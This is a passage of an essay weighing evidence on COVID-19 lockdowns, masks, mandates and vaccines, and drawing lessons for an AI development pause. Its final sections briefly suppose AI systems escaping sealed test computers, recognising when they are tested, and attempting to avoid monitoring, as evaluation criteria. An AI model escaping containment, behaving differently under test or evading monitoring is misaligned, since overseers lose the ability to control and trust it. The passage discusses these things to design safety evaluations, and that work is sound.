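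Their 3.2% estimate is also less certain than it sounds, because it is a weighted average of eight studies whose results ranged from 35% fewer deaths to 12% more. The unweighted average is 8.9%. In *Did lockdowns work?*, the same researchers estimated a 10.7% reduction from studies of particular measures. The IEA, the free-market think tank that published the book, equates the 3.2% figure with 1,700 deaths prevented in England and Wales.

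The American evidence depends heavily on which months are counted. *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths* (Ruhm, 2024) compared the states from July 2020 to June 2022 and estimated that if every state had copied the ten strictest, the country would have had 10–21% fewer excess deaths, or very roughly 115,000 to 245,000 fewer. Macedo and Lee had found no advantage for strict states before vaccines arrived. One difference is that Ruhm left out the first four months. From March to May 2020, Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York had 12% of the population and half of the COVID-19 deaths, when nearly every state had similar rules. He thinks those states were hit so hard mostly through bad luck.

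| Source | Comparison | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Herby and colleagues | average lockdown against recommendations alone, spring 2020 | 3.2% |
| Herby and colleagues | the same, from studies of particular measures | 10.7% |
| Ruhm | every state as strict as the top ten, against what happened, over two years | 10–21% |
| UK Covid-19 Inquiry | all English measures one week earlier, first wave only | 48% |

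### Masks and the Cochrane review

In January 2023 Tom Jefferson and colleagues updated a review of ways to stop respiratory viruses by Cochrane, an international network that combines the results of medical trials. In the pooled trials that tested for influenza or COVID-19, people asked to wear surgical masks were infected about as often as people who were not asked (a risk ratio of 1.01). Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference, and the New York Times columnist Bret Stephens wrote that mask mandates "did nothing".

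In March Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the claim that the review showed masks don't work "inaccurate and misleading". The risk ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.72 to 1.42, so masks might have prevented more than a quarter of infections or caused more of them. Many of the trials studied influenza before 2020, and many participants did not wear the masks they were given. The review therefore tested the effect of asking people to wear masks, as governments do, but could not show the effect of wearing one.

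The largest mask trial, led by Jason Abaluck and Mushfiq Mobarak, covered about 340,000 adults in Bangladeshi villages. Free masks and reminders raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and confirmed illness fell by about 9%. That is a modest gain from a cheap and harmless precaution. Critics are right that officials sounded surer than the trials justified, but so did people who said the trials had proved masks useless.

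### Mandates

Ruhm found lower excess deaths in states that required masks or made public employees get vaccinated, but almost no relationship between excess deaths and closures or limits on gatherings. This pattern supports critics of lockdowns and defenders of mandates about equally. But Ruhm classified states by the vaccine mandates they had in February 2022, and those mandates can't have prevented deaths in late 2020, when the gap between strict and lax states was among its widest. States that later adopted mandates probably differed in other ways that reduced deaths.

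Other studies disagree about whether mandates raised vaccination. Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues estimated that 2021 rules requiring proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants raised the share of people vaccinated by up to 5 percentage points in Canada, 8 in France and 12 in Italy. Stephen Rains and Adam Richards compared American states that required vaccination for some workers with states that banned such requirements. They found no difference in uptake of the first COVID-19 vaccines, and lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines in the states with mandates. The results may differ because the entry rules affected anyone who wanted to eat at a restaurant, while the American mandates covered few people.

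### The deaths that dropped out of the argument

Scott Alexander, who had wanted tougher action in February 2020, later concluded that most lockdown-type measures were borderline on economic grounds and far from worthwhile once lost enjoyment was counted. In *The Other Covid Reckoning* (Astral Codex Ten), he nevertheless complained that people still argue about masks, school closures and the laboratory leak while almost nobody mentions the 1.2 million Americans who died, about 250,000 of them under 65. He was struck that people say the pandemic taught them that scientists always exaggerate. He thinks that if Americans had known the death toll in advance, they would have found the warnings understated.

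He gives two explanations. People who lost a job or a year of school can complain, but the dead cannot. People also enjoy a controversy, and nobody disputes that 1.2 million deaths were bad.

Some of his readers then did argue that doctors had attributed ordinary deaths to the virus, so he defended the count in Astral Codex Ten's *The Evidence That A Million Americans*. Relabelling deaths would not change the total number of deaths, which rose by more than the official COVID-19 count. Wallace-Wells puts the excess at about 1.5 million, compared with 1.22 million official deaths, in *The Covid Alarmists Were Closer to the Truth Than Anyone Else*. Ruhm's comparison found fewer excess deaths in states with stricter restrictions, which is evidence against blaming the restrictions for some of the excess.

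### Laws, vaccines and budgets since 2021

By September 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently weakened public health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. By March 2022, Ruhm reports, 13 states had banned vaccine mandates for public employees or schools and 7 had banned mask requirements in schools. The Supreme Court had also blocked a federal rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested. In September 2025 Florida's surgeon general said the state would try to end all vaccine mandates, including those for schoolchildren.

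The share of US kindergartners with both doses of measles vaccine fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, below the level of about 95% that usually prevents outbreaks. In 2025 the US had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most in over thirty years. Vaccine exemptions were already rising before the pandemic, so the backlash against pandemic precautions may have sped up the decline without starting it.

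The federal government also cut its preparations for another pandemic. In August 2025 Kennedy's health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines were the type that reached the public fastest in 2020. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Britain, by contrast, is still reviewing what it did during the pandemic, and the Inquiry published its seventh report, the *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), in November.

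### Overreach or success

People may turn against a precaution because it went too far, or because it worked so well that they no longer believe in the danger. Comparing people who took the precaution with people who didn't can often show which of these happened. For schools, the comparison with Europe supports critics who say the precautions went too far.

The evidence on vaccines favours their defenders. In April 2026 the Inquiry's fourth report cited an estimate that vaccination had saved about 475,000 lives in England and Scotland. Craig and Jones, who campaign against the vaccination programme, replied in *Module 4 began with its Answers* that the estimate depends on a world without vaccines that "was never observed". They also cited the regulator's letter about the 23,000 figure as proof that the Inquiry overstates its models. Their demand that the Inquiry state the uncertainty is fair,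 and the Inquiry's earlier carelessness made it easier for them to attack a much stronger claim. But nobody ever observes what would have happened without a precaution, so their objection alone would rule out crediting any precaution with success. There is also direct evidence for vaccines from Pfizer's original trial, in which 162 people fell ill with COVID-19 after a placebo and 8 after the vaccine.

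Officials can also abuse the preparedness paradox. Anyone who imposed a pointless rule can claim that things would have been worse without it, but the absence of a disaster is no better evidence for that claim than for the critics' view. The swine flu vaccination of 1976 prevented nothing, because the expected epidemic never came. Making the vaccine was still reasonable given what officials knew in March, but it was unreasonable to vaccinate 40 million people when no second outbreak had appeared by October.

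### What to settle before slowing AI

If a slowdown in AI development prevented a catastrophe, people would see the delayed products and lower share prices but not the catastrophe. They would also have no comparison like Sweden, which had looser COVID-19 restrictions than most of Europe in early 2020. Supporters of a slowdown could claim credit for every quiet year, whether or not the slowdown had prevented anything. Both sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how to judge it, which governments mostly failed to do for their COVID-19 measures in 2020.

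Anyone imposing a precaution could begin by asking, as Russell Alexander did in 1976, what new evidence would change the decision. Hallett said in *Module 2 Report* that Britain's four governments should have had plans for lifting restrictions from the outset, and that none had one when they locked down. The governments did better in 2021. England's plan for leaving its last lockdown set four tests and required at least five weeks between steps, and ministers postponed the final step by four weeks when the Delta variant spread. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 was short, but outsiders had no comparable list of tests for judging whether it ended too soon.

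An AI pause could end when a system passes a stated test. For example, outside evaluators might try 300 times to make it break out of a sealed computer and fail every time. If the system escaped in 1% of attempts on average, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so this result would be good evidence that the rate is below 1% under test conditions. The evidence would be weaker for a system that can tell when people are testing it.

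An end date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to extend a precaution, as Pennsylvania's 21-day limit does, but it can also fall at the wrong moment. In autumn 2020, ministers in Northern Ireland extended their restrictions for a week, let them lapse for a week and then brought them back for two weeks. Hallett notes that cases rose by 25% in the week without restrictions. A date that forces a vote on renewal is safer than one that ends the precaution automatically. Rival AI companies might also wait out a pause with a fixed end and use the time to prepare their next training runs.

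A published cost estimate would give critics and supporters the same figure to argue about. In the example at the start, the break-even point was a cut of 3 percentage points in the chance of disaster. Anyone proposing an AI pause could publish the equivalent figure and explain why they expect the pause to reduce the risk by more than that. Costs are easy to misstate in either direction. American federal relief came to over $5 trillion, according to Boston Review's *How Did We Fare on COVID-19?*, but that total isn't the cost of the restrictions, because the virus would have damaged the economy without them and relief payments moved money between people instead of destroying it.

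The hardest part is agreeing on what would count as success. The Royal Society wants researchers to settle international protocols for trials before the next pandemic, and to study costs as well as benefits. Bendavid and Patel titled their account of their own models *100,000 models show that not much was learned about stopping the Covid-19 pandemic*. Even a protocol written beforehand can omit a rule that turns out to matter. Herby and colleagues published theirs in 2021 but acknowledge that they mistakenly left out their decision to exclude studies that looked only at timing. Timing is the subject on which they and the Inquiry disagree most.

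AI companies could slow down at different times, so that evaluators could compare those that had slowed down with those that had not. The evaluators would count incidents such as unauthorised break-ins and attempts to avoid monitoring, using definitions fixed beforehand. If the companies that had slowed down had no fewer incidents, that would be a reason to drop the policy. If they had fewer, supporters could say that slowing down had made today's systems safer, but not that it had prevented extinction.
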